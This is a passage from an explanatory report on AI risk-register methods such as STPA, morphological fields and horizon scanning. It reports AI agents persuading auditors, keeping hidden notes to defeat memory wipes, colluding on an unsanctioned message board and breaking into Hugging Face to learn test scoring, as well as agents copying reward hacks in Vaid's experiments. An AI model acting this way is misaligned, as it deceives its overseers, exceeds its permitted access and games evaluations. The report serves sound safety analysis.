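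Mylius lists 14 entities, among them teams, models and other software, and six losses. His threat model has 18 hazards, of which he shows four. He then follows one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, through one hazard, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside. He shows 15 unsafe control actions and works out causal scenarios for four of them:

- The security team notices an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research.
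- The agent persuades the auditor to approve suspicious work.
- The agent leaves itself notes in files, so that it keeps information after the company has wiped its memory.
- A software bug makes the memory wipe ineffective.

Only the bug is a simple malfunction. The delayed shutdown is probably the most useful result, because someone who examined only the model and its monitors would have no reason to ask whether the security team had the authority to act.

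Mylius concludes that STPA identified new causes and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. He does not count how many causes were missing from the sketch, and Korbak and colleagues had not meant it to be exhaustive. The sketch may also be easy to improve on. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize frontier AI safety cases in general for focusing on the decision to deploy and neglecting risk management during development.

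Mylius worked alone and on paper, using four examples chosen for their variety. This can show that the method is usable on such a system and that it leads to organizational as well as technical causes. It can't show that the method finds more than another would in the same time, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results. His best evidence of practical value comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that estimate depends on hindsight and the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services. Mylius recommends that AI companies run their own pilots, compare the results with their existing lists and record the cost. The comparison would be fairer if a second team used SWIFT for the same number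 of hours.

### When the parts are AI agents

Interactions are harder to foresee between AI agents, which can choose their own steps and respond to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways that groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where people do not want them to, as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high. The report also describes seven risk factors, including network effects and emergent agency, which is when a group has abilities or goals that its members lack.

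These categories become useful when a team turns them into scenarios. Suppose the chatbot company has one agent summarize flagged conversations and another alert the user's emergency contact. Each could treat the other's log entry as proof that someone has called the contact, and then nobody would call. This is miscoordination, and testing either agent alone would not reveal it.

Agents can also pool abilities. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few. When asked to produce insecure code, each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. Together they succeeded 43 percent of the time, because each did the subtasks that suited it. A register with one entry per model would understate what someone could do with both.

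### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is an unusually good test of earlier risk lists because independent investigators described how the agents interacted. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

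The investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. There is strong evidence that the agents under investigation communicated on a large scale, but their motives are less certain.

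OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of behavior that contributed to the incident: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without authorization and adopting goals from other agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for the test. At least one condition of this compound scenario was already public, since METR (2026) had reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them.

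Feedback also failed. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. In STPA, this would count as a controller acting on incomplete information.

Several published lists had entries that resemble the incident:

| Published | Source | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues | Groups of agents that find new weaknesses to attack together, or gain abilities their members lack |
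| September 2025 | Mylius | An agent that creates unauthorized communication channels, for example to outside services |
| December 2025 | Darius and colleagues | Communication that emerges among agents and makes the whole system more fragile |

In May 2026, two months before the attack, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* described agents coordinating to get around safety limits that apply to each agent individually. Under a loose matching rule, the incident therefore counts as foreseen. A strict rule would require an entry in which agents in supposedly separate tests communicate through a service they share and attack an outside company. None of these four entries is that specific. Darius and colleagues, for instance, based theirs on an imagined power grid whose agents invent signals that people can't read. Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of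 no case in which collective agency among advanced AI agents posed an obvious risk.

Mylius's scenario, in which an agent leaves notes in files to get around a memory wipe, came close to the first step in the chain. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began when an agent left a note in an external system as a memory aid and other agents came across it. Asking who else could read the notes would have brought Mylius's scenario closer to what OpenAI found.

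This comparison favors the lists, because matches are easier to see once the incident is known. It also covers only published work, and OpenAI may have had a more detailed private register. Still, the public record suggests that the category was available more than a year before the incident. Companies needed someone to work out how it applied to their own shared services.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

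Nobody ran the same test without the message board, so the incident can't show how much one agent's behavior depends on what it sees others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming tasks in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade cheating and allowed them to report the problem instead.

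Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When teams started with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, with no example to follow. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the instructions, saying that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

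In another experiment, Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors. The share that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12 percent.

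An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. The reviewer worked almost perfectly, and the record showed the agents what had happened, as its designers intended. A register that listed only "the reviewer misses a cheat" would have left out most of this problem.

The results vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The percentages may not apply to other work, but the experiments show that an agent that rarely fails alone may fail more often in a group. If the chatbot company used AI agents to close crisis cases, its register should include a scenario in which an agent wrongly dismisses a case as a joke and closes it, the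 system accepts this, and other agents copy it.

### What STPA costs and where it stops

STPA can miss interactions that its control diagram leaves out. A diagram drawn from OpenAI's design would have shown the test agents as isolated. To find the message board, an analyst would have had to ask what else could pass through each service the agents shared. The chatbot company should compare its diagram with logs and ask the reviewers what they actually do at night.

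The method takes time and produces many scenarios. Suppose the chatbot's diagram has 20 control actions. Four prompts for each make 80 questions. If half reveal something unsafe, and each unsafe action has three plausible causes, the team has 120 scenarios to assess. STPA provides no probabilities to rank them. Mylius suggests starting with the most important losses and hazards, which would reduce the work. But three of the four unsafe control actions he follows lead to the same 12 of his 18 hazards, so sorting by hazard would hardly distinguish between them. The company will need separate estimates of likelihood and severity, and may have to merge scenarios that share a control.

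The team can still miss compound scenarios, because it examines one control action at a time and has to think of the coinciding conditions itself. To check combinations systematically, it needs a table of conditions and their possible values.

STPA is least suited to harms that nobody controls. Reid and colleagues describe open environments where agents from many organizations interact without a central authority, and where failures may appear only across the whole population of agents. The helpline that loses its funding is a smaller case. Thousands of lonely people each decide to talk to a chatbot instead, and none of those decisions is an unsafe control action. An analyst could add the city council to the diagram and write "the council does not replace the funding", but the company can't direct the council. Tracing consequences outward, as in a Futures Wheel, is a more natural way to find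 this scenario. The scenario still belongs in the register, with the name of the person at the company who will raise it with the council and a note that it has no owner.

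## Enumerating combinations with morphological and cross-impact analysis

An STPA team finds a compound scenario only if someone thinks of the conditions that coincide. Discussing every combination would remove this reliance on luck, but it would take too long. If the chatbot company has listed 40 hazards, they form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. At five minutes each, the pairs would take 65 hours and the groups of three more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time meetings.

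Morphological analysis sorts conditions into a table and rules out combinations that can't occur, leaving fewer to examine. Cross-impact analysis estimates how each condition changes the probability of the others. Both methods can produce scenarios that no participant would have suggested, but only from conditions that someone has included.

### A table that contains 1,024 scenarios

Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the late 1940s, according to *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015). He worked by hand and judged each pair of conditions either possible or impossible. Software has allowed finer judgments since the mid-1990s, as *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains.

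The team first chooses parameters and lists the values each can take. The result is a morphological field, in which a scenario combines one value from each parameter. This field is for the companion chatbot.

| | User | Time with the chatbot | What the chatbot does | What the crisis service does | Who else could step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lonely adult in good health | First day | Agrees with a false belief | Misses the conversation | Someone at home |
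| 2 | Bereaved adult | First month | Gives a wrong dose | Flags it, but the queue is full | A relative who phones |
| 3 | Adult in a psychiatric relapse | A year or more | Brings up an old secret | Flags it, but nobody on shift reads the language | A school |
| 4 | Teenager who gave a false age | Back after a long break | Has a new personality after an update | Flags it, and a reviewer takes over at once | Nobody |

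Five parameters with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 scenarios. The team can check pairs of values instead of reading every scenario. There are ten pairs of parameters, each with 16 pairs of values, so the team makes 160 checks. A sixth parameter with four values would quadruple the number of scenarios to 4,096 but raise the checks only to 240.

For each pair, the team asks whether the two values could occur together. Striking out one pair removes every scenario that contains it, which is 64 of the 1,024. Suppose the team strikes out eight pairs:

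- "First day" with "brings up an old secret" and with "has a new personality", because a new user has no history with the chatbot.
- "Gives a wrong dose" with each of the three values in which the filter flags the conversation, because the filter looks for signs of crisis and not for medical questions.
- "A school" with each of the three adults.

Eight of the 160 judgments removed 44 percent of the field, leaving 572 scenarios. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that fields typically shrink by 90 or even 99 percent. The chatbot's field stays large because most of its conditions can coincide.

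Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for striking out a pair of values. They may contradict each other logically, experience may show that they don't occur together, or people may find the combination unacceptable. The last ground suits a government choosing a policy, but a risk register shouldn't use it. If a team says it would never leave the queue full at night, it has a reason to hire reviewers, but the scenario should stay in the register.

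The checks also expose vague wording. A team that can't decide whether "nobody" is compatible with "teenager" has to specify whether "nobody" means that no one is in the house or that no one would notice. Ritchey calls this stage a "garbage detector" and advises teams to write down the reason for each judgment immediately, before they forget it. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) used the method to imagine distant futures. A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, and people then scored each pair's consistency from 0 to 3. That seems a sensible way to get through 160 checks without letting a model delete scenarios by itself.

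Ritchey suggests merging neighboring values that get the same judgments throughout the field, which would damage a risk register. The three adult users in the chatbot's field get the same judgments, since each is compatible with everything except a school. But a bereaved user and a user in a psychiatric relapse face different dangers and need different controls, so the company should list them separately.

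### Every pair in 16 scenarios

Writing out 572 chains of events would still take months. Statisticians who design experiments have a way to choose a small sample that includes every pair of values. The field has five parameters with four values each, which makes 160 pairs, and each scenario contains ten of them. Sixteen scenarios therefore include every pair if no pair appears twice. Such a set is called an orthogonal array, and one exists for a field of this size.

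In the grid below, the rows show the user and the columns show the time with the chatbot, numbered as in the field. The three digits in each cell are the values of the other parameters, from left to right.

| User | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| 2 | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| 3 | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| 4 | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

The cell for user 2 and time 3 contains 412. Together, these values describe a bereaved adult who has used the chatbot for a year or more when an update changes its personality. The crisis filter misses the conversation, and the only person who could step in is a relative who phones. Someone still has to turn these values into a chain of events. For example, a widow has talked every night to a persona that uses her husband's turns of phrase, until an update removes them. She writes that she has lost him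 again, which the filter classifies as ordinary grief, and she tells her son on the phone that she is fine. She stops eating and is in hospital a month later.

Striking out pairs cuts the field almost in half but makes this sample larger, so someone has to write more chains. Eight of the 16 scenarios contain one of the struck-out pairs. The team can't simply drop these scenarios, because each also contains nine pairs that appear nowhere else in the sample. The smallest set that includes all 152 permitted pairs and no forbidden ones has 20 scenarios.

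The 16 scenarios cover every pair of values but only 160 of the field's 640 groups of three. For example, they include a bereaved user with a full queue, a bereaved user with nobody to step in, and a full queue with nobody to step in, but no scenario combines all three conditions. If the harm needs all three, the sample misses it. The smallest set that covers every group of three has 64 scenarios, which is a lot for a small company to write but far fewer than the full 1,024.

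If the team already knows which harm it fears, a fault tree may be quicker. Touzet and colleagues explain that it works backward from one harm through "and" and "or" branches to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause it. The seven techniques they describe for building AI risk scenarios include neither morphological nor cross-impact analysis. Fault trees and fishbone diagrams both start from a known harm, so they can't replace the morphological field.

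### How one event changes the odds of another

A morphological field shows that an update and a full queue can coincide, but not whether one makes the other more likely. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to account for such influences. In *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), Gordon recalls that they first used it in a game called Future. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they flipped the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely. Gordon and a colleague turned the game into a computer program in 1968.

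A study usually includes between 10 and 40 events. Experts estimate the probability of each event, then estimate it again assuming each of the others has occurred. Each pair of events needs two of these conditional judgments, because an update's effect on the queue differs from the queue's effect on an update, so 40 events require 40 × 39 = 1,560. A computer then runs the simulation many times and counts how often each event occurs.

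Suppose the reviewers' queue has a 20 percent chance of overflowing in a given week, which is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Experts think an upsetting model update would raise the chance to 50 percent, or odds of 1, so the update multiplies the odds by four. In one run, a public holiday has already raised the odds to 0.5. The update then raises them to 2, a chance of 67 percent. The program has estimated a combination that no expert considered, but the estimate relies on the assumption that the two influences multiply. That may be wrong if the holiday also keeps the engineers from reversing the update.

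The method can also catch careless estimates. In Gordon's example, two events have chances of 50 and 60 percent. Both must occur in at least 10 of 100 imagined futures, so if the likelier event occurs, the other has at least about a 17 percent chance. An expert who answers "zero" has made a mistake in at least one of the estimates.

### A balance worked by hand

Many experts are reluctant to give probabilities for events with no track record. With cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, they only have to rate each influence on a state from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Researchers use it mainly for energy, climate and sustainability, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the institute where he developed the method.

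The chatbot company could apply it to three factors: how heavily users rely on the chatbot, how long the reviewers' queue is, and whether the reviewer budget is frozen or rising. In this invented matrix, each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Light reliance | Heavy reliance | Short queue | Long queue | Frozen budget | Rising budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light reliance | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
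| Heavy reliance | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Short queue | +1 | −1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Long queue | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Frozen budget | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Rising budget | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 | | |

To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows for its three states and adds up each column. The scenario is consistent if every chosen state scores at least as high as its alternatives. For light reliance, a short queue and a frozen budget, the sums are:

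- Reliance: light +1 + 0 = +1, heavy −1 + 0 = −1.
- Queue: short +2 − 1 = +1, long −2 + 1 = −1.
- Budget: frozen +1 + 2 = +3, rising −1 − 2 = −3.

Each chosen state wins, so the scenario is consistent. Now take heavy reliance, a long queue and a frozen budget:

- Reliance: heavy +1 + 0 = +1, light −1 + 0 = −1.
- Queue: long +2 + 1 = +3, short −2 − 1 = −3.
- Budget: frozen −1 − 2 = −3, rising +1 + 2 = +3.

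The frozen budget scores lower than its alternative, so the scenario is inconsistent. The other six combinations are also inconsistent, so the calm scenario is the only consistent one of the eight.

This is a poor result for a risk register, because the rule selects situations that sustain themselves and people often get hurt in situations that don't. The matrix includes the reasonable judgment that a long queue will lead managers to spend more, so a long queue with a frozen budget can't last indefinitely. But it could last for the three months managers take to approve the money and train new reviewers, and a suicidal user could be waiting in the queue then.

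Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, show that the rule can exclude most or all scenarios. In one of Weimer-Jehle's own examples, only 3 of 324 scenarios are consistent, and in a three-factor matrix they construct, none of the 27 is. They object that analyzing so few scenarios may neglect the risk in all the others, whereas a safety assessment should err on the side of overestimating risk. An analyst can add dangerous scenarios back by hand, but the method provides no way to judge whether they have added enough.

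They propose to keep every scenario and ask experts how many times more likely one condition becomes when another is present. Suppose the queue overflows on 20 percent of nights and 5 percent of nights are holidays. The two would coincide on 1 percent of nights if they were independent, but on 3 percent if an overflow is three times as likely on a holiday as on the average night. A program then finds the highest and lowest total risk compatible with all the answers. This method is much better suited to a register, although someone still has to estimate the harm in each scenario.

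Cross-impact balances are useful for adding scenarios to a list, and safer for that than for deciding which to delete. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* applied them to published climate scenarios because the usual way of choosing storylines could leave out important futures. A workshop that writes three or four stories may well overlook a consistent combination that a program would find.

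Both methods also return a set of conditions rather than a chain of events. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) tries to correct this with a program that starts from a known situation and applies permitted events, such as one country breaking off an alliance. The program produces one chain for each outcome it can reach in up to five events. Starting from relations among six countries on January 1, 2021, it generated eight outcomes, which included all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. In a second trial, on shipping, it generated the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The researchers built the model after these events, so hindsight may have helped them choose the countries and the permitted events.

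### Combinations of AI futures and AI harms

The British government has used morphological analysis to prepare for AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes how officials and more than 70 experts built an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. They chose five uncertainties, such as AI's capability and its safety, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking the outcomes against one another left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 update has six uncertainties and again five scenarios, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

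The report's five contrasting futures are meant to test whether a policy is robust, and they are enough for that. The report does not present them as exhaustive. They would make a poor register, because voting for the most informative scenarios also removes possible ones. They also describe settings in which harm could occur rather than specific harm scenarios. The chatbot company could use "Transformation Economy", in which AI displaces many workers, by asking how its product would affect users who had just lost their jobs. Some might talk to the persona all day, and the helplines it recommends might be busier than usual.

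Other AI researchers have used these methods. The think tank CFG built scenarios of advanced AI partly with morphological analysis, and acknowledges that its process may not be practical for other studies. Koessler and Schuett cite research from 2023 that used cross-impact analysis to generate futures for AI worldwide and found that each cluster of futures carried different risks. Koessler and Schuett consider the method very complex and suggest that AI companies use it for particularly important decisions, for example to understand how competition might develop.

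Crossing parameters can also produce test cases directly. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model acting as a manager would harm people to reach a business goal. It crosses 11 domains, such as healthcare and agriculture, with 8 subtypes of harm and 4 incentives for the model, such as avoiding being shut down, which gives 352 combinations. Three language models each wrote a case for every combination, and people who rated examples gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for realism.

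The grid ensured that every domain had a case of, say, social isolation, which would be easy to forget in construction or insurance. But the 352 cases left gaps. One of the models refused to write a few cases, all under the same incentive, which was to secure a backup copy of itself. The two subtypes of physical harm were minor injury and temporary illness, so no combination required a death. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are not exhaustive.

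### Complete over the chosen parameters

A morphological field contains every combination of its listed values, but it leaves out any scenario that depends on something unlisted. None of the chatbot's 1,024 scenarios includes a user who runs into debt, because no parameter concerns money. They also leave out the woman whose former partner makes fake pictures of her, because the first column lists only users. Gordon gives the same warning about cross-impact analysis, where the study omits any influence that is not on the list of events.

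The British scenarios show how a missing parameter can hide a distinction. The 2023 set treated job losses as part of how widely people adopt AI. After reviewers commented, the government made them a separate uncertainty, so that the new set could distinguish between futures with AI everywhere in which most people keep their jobs and those in which many do not. Checking pairs in the original field would not have revealed the problem.

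Adding "none of the above" to each parameter makes a field logically complete, and Ritchey recommends it wherever no listed value fits. Like Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all entry, however, it doesn't identify anything engineers could fix. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) reports that specialists who have to show that a nuclear waste repository will be safe have not even agreed on what makes a set of scenarios comprehensive.

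Checking values in pairs can leave in impossible combinations and remove possible ones. Three conditions can be impossible together even when any two are possible. For example, the chatbot company might be able to afford any two of a second filter, a night shift and a Portuguese-speaking reviewer, but not all three. The field would keep that combination, but this wastes only the time someone takes to notice it. Wrongly striking out a pair is worse, because nobody will read the scenarios that contained it.

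Two of the exclusions in the chatbot's field were mistakes of this kind. "First day" can occur with "brings up an old secret" if the memory store mixes up two accounts and a new user reads what a stranger confided a year ago. The pair was excluded as a contradiction on the assumption that the secret was the user's own. "Gives a wrong dose" can also occur in a flagged conversation, though that pair was excluded because the filter doesn't flag medical questions. A bereaved woman could write that she can't go on and then ask how many sleeping tablets are safe. The filter flags the first message, the conversation joins a full queue, and the chatbot answers the second message with a dangerous number. Restoring the three dose pairs alone would bring back 156 scenarios.

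Ritchey advises teams to stay open to combinations that at first seem impossible or weird, and the method has a mark for pairs that are possible but far-fetched. A register team should use that mark freely and rule out very few pairs, since 16 scenarios can cover the pairs anyway. Before relying on the field, the team should also check whether every scenario already in the register fits somewhere in it. Account theft, for example, doesn't fit in the chatbot's field because no parameter allows for a person who intends harm.

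## Horizon scanning and weak signals

The chatbot's morphological field combines conditions that exist today, so it includes no values for laws not yet passed or kinds of customer the company hasn't yet had. Horizon scanning is a regular search for early evidence of such outside changes. It adds scenarios that are impossible or unlikely now but could become likely even if the company doesn't change its code. Five invented examples show the range.

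| Change outside the company | Scenario it would make possible |
|---|---|
| New use | Care homes give the chatbot to residents at night, and staff rely on it to notice a fall |
| New actor | Criminals sell scripts that coax a persona into repeating what a user has confided |
| Price | Voice calls become so cheap that the company lifts its time limit, and a manic user talks for three days without sleep |
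| Law | Strict age checks on apps for teenagers drive them to an adult app that asks only for a birth date |
| Linked technology | Phones gain assistants that can spend money, and a user's assistant buys a gift whenever the persona sounds sad |

### What makes a signal weak

The oil crisis of the 1970s caught many large firms unprepared. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, pointed out that most of these firms had modern forecasting and planning systems, whose absence people had blamed for earlier surprises of this kind. He wanted managers to start investigating earlier, while the evidence was still vague.

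Ansoff distinguished five levels of knowledge about a threat or opportunity (summarized in Mankelwicz and Kitahara, *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*). At the lowest level, a manager senses only that a threat exists. At the next, the manager knows what is causing it. The higher levels add its concrete effects, then the possible responses, and finally the outcome. A weak signal provides only the two lowest levels. A register entry needs at least the third, because nobody can write a chain of events without knowing any concrete effects. A team therefore needs to keep weak signals somewhere else, such as on a watch list, while it learns more.

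Most items on a watch list will probably come to nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) explains that people can be sure whether a signal was an early sign of a trend only after the trend has appeared or failed to appear. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a literature review, argues that researchers still need to clarify the concept of a weak signal. For a register team, it is enough to define one roughly as a report of an outside change that would create a new scenario if it continued.

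A company can receive such a report and still do nothing. In 1979, according to Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi, in *Information filters as one of the means of managing strategic fit*, Ansoff described three filters that a signal has to pass. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, explain how they work:

- The surveillance filter is the set of methods a firm uses to gather information. A chatbot company that reads only AI news will not see a report in a magazine for care homes.
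- The mentality filter is the managers' picture of their own business. A manager may read the report and dismiss it because "we sell to individuals".
- The power filter operates when a signal threatens someone's position. Managers who would become less important try to ignore or delay it, for instance by asking for more data.

Ilmola and Kuusi expect an open question to bring in a wider range of signals than a narrow one. They also expect group discussion to deepen people's understanding of a signal but reduce the range of signals, because members settle on a shared interpretation. This is a reason to collect signals from each person separately and anonymously before anyone discusses them.

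### The procedure

The best-documented scans come from nature conservation. In 2006, President George W. Bush announced a program to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, which became apparent much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall the uncomfortable thought that they could have foreseen the issue if they had been looking. Sutherland and his colleagues ran the first global scan in 2009 and have run one every year since. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the 17th, which used a modified Delphi method, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*.

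They began by deciding to look for issues that could affect biodiversity worldwide in the next five to ten years and that conservationists did not yet know well. The chatbot company might ask what outside change in the next two years could let its product cause a harm that it can't cause now. The shorter period makes sense because the rented model and the market both change quickly.

The 26 participants then drew on their own research and consulted about 700 other people by email, on social media and in conversation. The chatbot company's sources could include draft laws, reviews of rival apps, helpline newsletters, forums where users swap tips, and AI incident databases.

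Each participant then submitted two to five issues, for a total of 96. The organizers removed six about current funding cuts and merged some duplicates, leaving 88. Participants privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. They received the list in one of three orders, so that the same issues did not always come last, when people were tired. The organizers converted the scores to ranks, dropped issues that more than 55 percent of participants had already heard of, and let participants argue for keeping issues that would otherwise be dropped. This left 35 issues.

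Before the workshop, each participant investigated four or five issues that someone else had submitted. The group discussed every issue and scored it again, and the 15 with the highest median ranks became the published list. The exercise is cheap, with an annual budget of £9,000 according to Sutherland and Ockendon, though this presumably leaves out most of the participants' time.

A company should change some of these rules for its risk register. The conservation scan drops well-known issues because its purpose is to tell readers something new. A register needs to include well-known changes too, so the team should count a change as new if it is missing from the register, even if participants have already heard of it. The team also has no reason to limit its list to 15 issues. It should score novelty, plausibility and impact separately, because a single combined score can hide an unlikely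 change that would do enormous damage.

The conservation procedure ends with a list for other people to act on. A company also has to assign each item a trigger, an observable event that moves it from the watch list into the register. The trigger must come early enough to leave time to build a control. If that takes three months, waiting for the first injury would be too late. Each item also needs a review date, when the team decides whether to keep, reword or drop it and records the reason.

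### One signal, from newspaper to register

Suppose a local newspaper reports in January that a care home has put a companion app, made by a rival of the chatbot company, on twelve residents' tablets so that the residents have company at night. One of the chatbot company's six reviewers, whose mother lives in another care home nearby, submits the story to the company's scan. The chatbot company now knows that something may be changing, but it doesn't yet have a harm scenario.

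Eight people privately score 30 items, and the care home story comes 14th. Several mark it down as implausible because the company sells only to individuals, which is an example of the mentality filter. Before the discussion, an engineer who did not submit the story phones two care homes and learns that both are short of night staff. One manager tells her he would gladly drop a night round if an app could listen for residents. After hearing this, the group ranks the item third.

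The team can now write a chain of events. A resident falls at two in the morning and tells the persona that she is on the floor. The persona comforts her. The crisis filter doesn't flag the message because it only checks for signs of suicide, and the night staff have skipped their round because they expect the app to alert them. A carer finds her at seven with hypothermia.

No care home uses the company's own product yet, so the scenario stays on the watch list, with a review in July. The trigger is a care provider asking for more than five subscriptions, or a single card paying for more than five accounts. The head of sales offers to watch for it but would earn a commission on any care home contract, so the team gives the job to the person who handles refunds, who already sees the payment records.

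In May, one card pays for nine accounts, and its billing address is a care home. Without the trigger, the company would have seen this only as good business. Instead, it adds the scenario to the register, along with the newspaper story, the engineer's notes, an owner and two possible controls. The company could train the filter to recognize falls and sudden illness, and it could forbid care providers to use the app in place of supervision.

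### How past scans fared

After ten annual scans, the conservation team reviewed the first one. *Ten Years On* traced how each of the 15 topics from 2009 had developed in the scientific literature and the news. The team also scored how much each topic's importance had changed.

| Outcome after about a decade | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects, as with microplastic pollution and synthetic meat | 5 |
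| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

Of the 15 topics, 11 (73 percent) had at least moderate effects. This is a good result, because the topics were obscure at the time. When the team surveyed conservation organizations in 2010, 77 percent of respondents had not heard of microplastics. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* estimates that the scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before they caught the public's attention, though these successes were selected in hindsight.

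The organizers were assessing their own work, however, and their standards were flexible. In their article for a general audience, Sutherland and Ockendon write that almost all the issues had grown in importance, a more favorable result than the table shows. Scientists also publish more papers on most subjects than they did a decade ago. A fairer test would be to compare the 15 topics with those the panel rejected in 2009 and see whether the chosen ones grew more.

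The scan for 2026 includes a shorter look back at six issues from 2016, one of them artificial superintelligence. Sutherland and colleagues conclude that this issue has developed rapidly, because conservationists now use AI to identify species, analyze images and sound, and draw maps. These changes are real, but they count as "superintelligence" only under a very loose matching rule. A scan with broadly worded issues will nearly always look successful ten years later.

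Another of the six issues was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. The warning may have been one of the most useful, although someone who counted only harms that occurred would call it a false alarm. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they can't determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that scans are meant to improve preparedness, not accuracy. That aim is reasonable but makes failure hard to detect, so a company should record what it did about each item as well as whether the change happened.

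Reviews of broader scans have similar limits. In 2010, the foresight program Future Agenda held 50 workshops in 25 countries on subjects including data, health and transport, and published 52 predictions for 2020. Its own review, *2020*, highlights only a selection of them, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

### False alarms and misses

*Ten Years On* measures something close to precision, the share of chosen items that were worth choosing. It does not measure recall, the share of all important developments that the scan caught, because it reviewed only the 15 published topics. The 11 successes could be most of what mattered to conservation in that decade or a small part of it.

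A team can usually improve recall only by accepting more false alarms. Suppose the chatbot company collects 200 items in a year, and ten of them come before a change that makes a new harm possible. The company could set a low, medium or high bar for keeping an item.

| Keep an item if | Items kept | Real warnings | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One participant wants it | 90 | 9 | 81 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
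| Half the participants want it | 30 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone wants it | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 50% | 30% |

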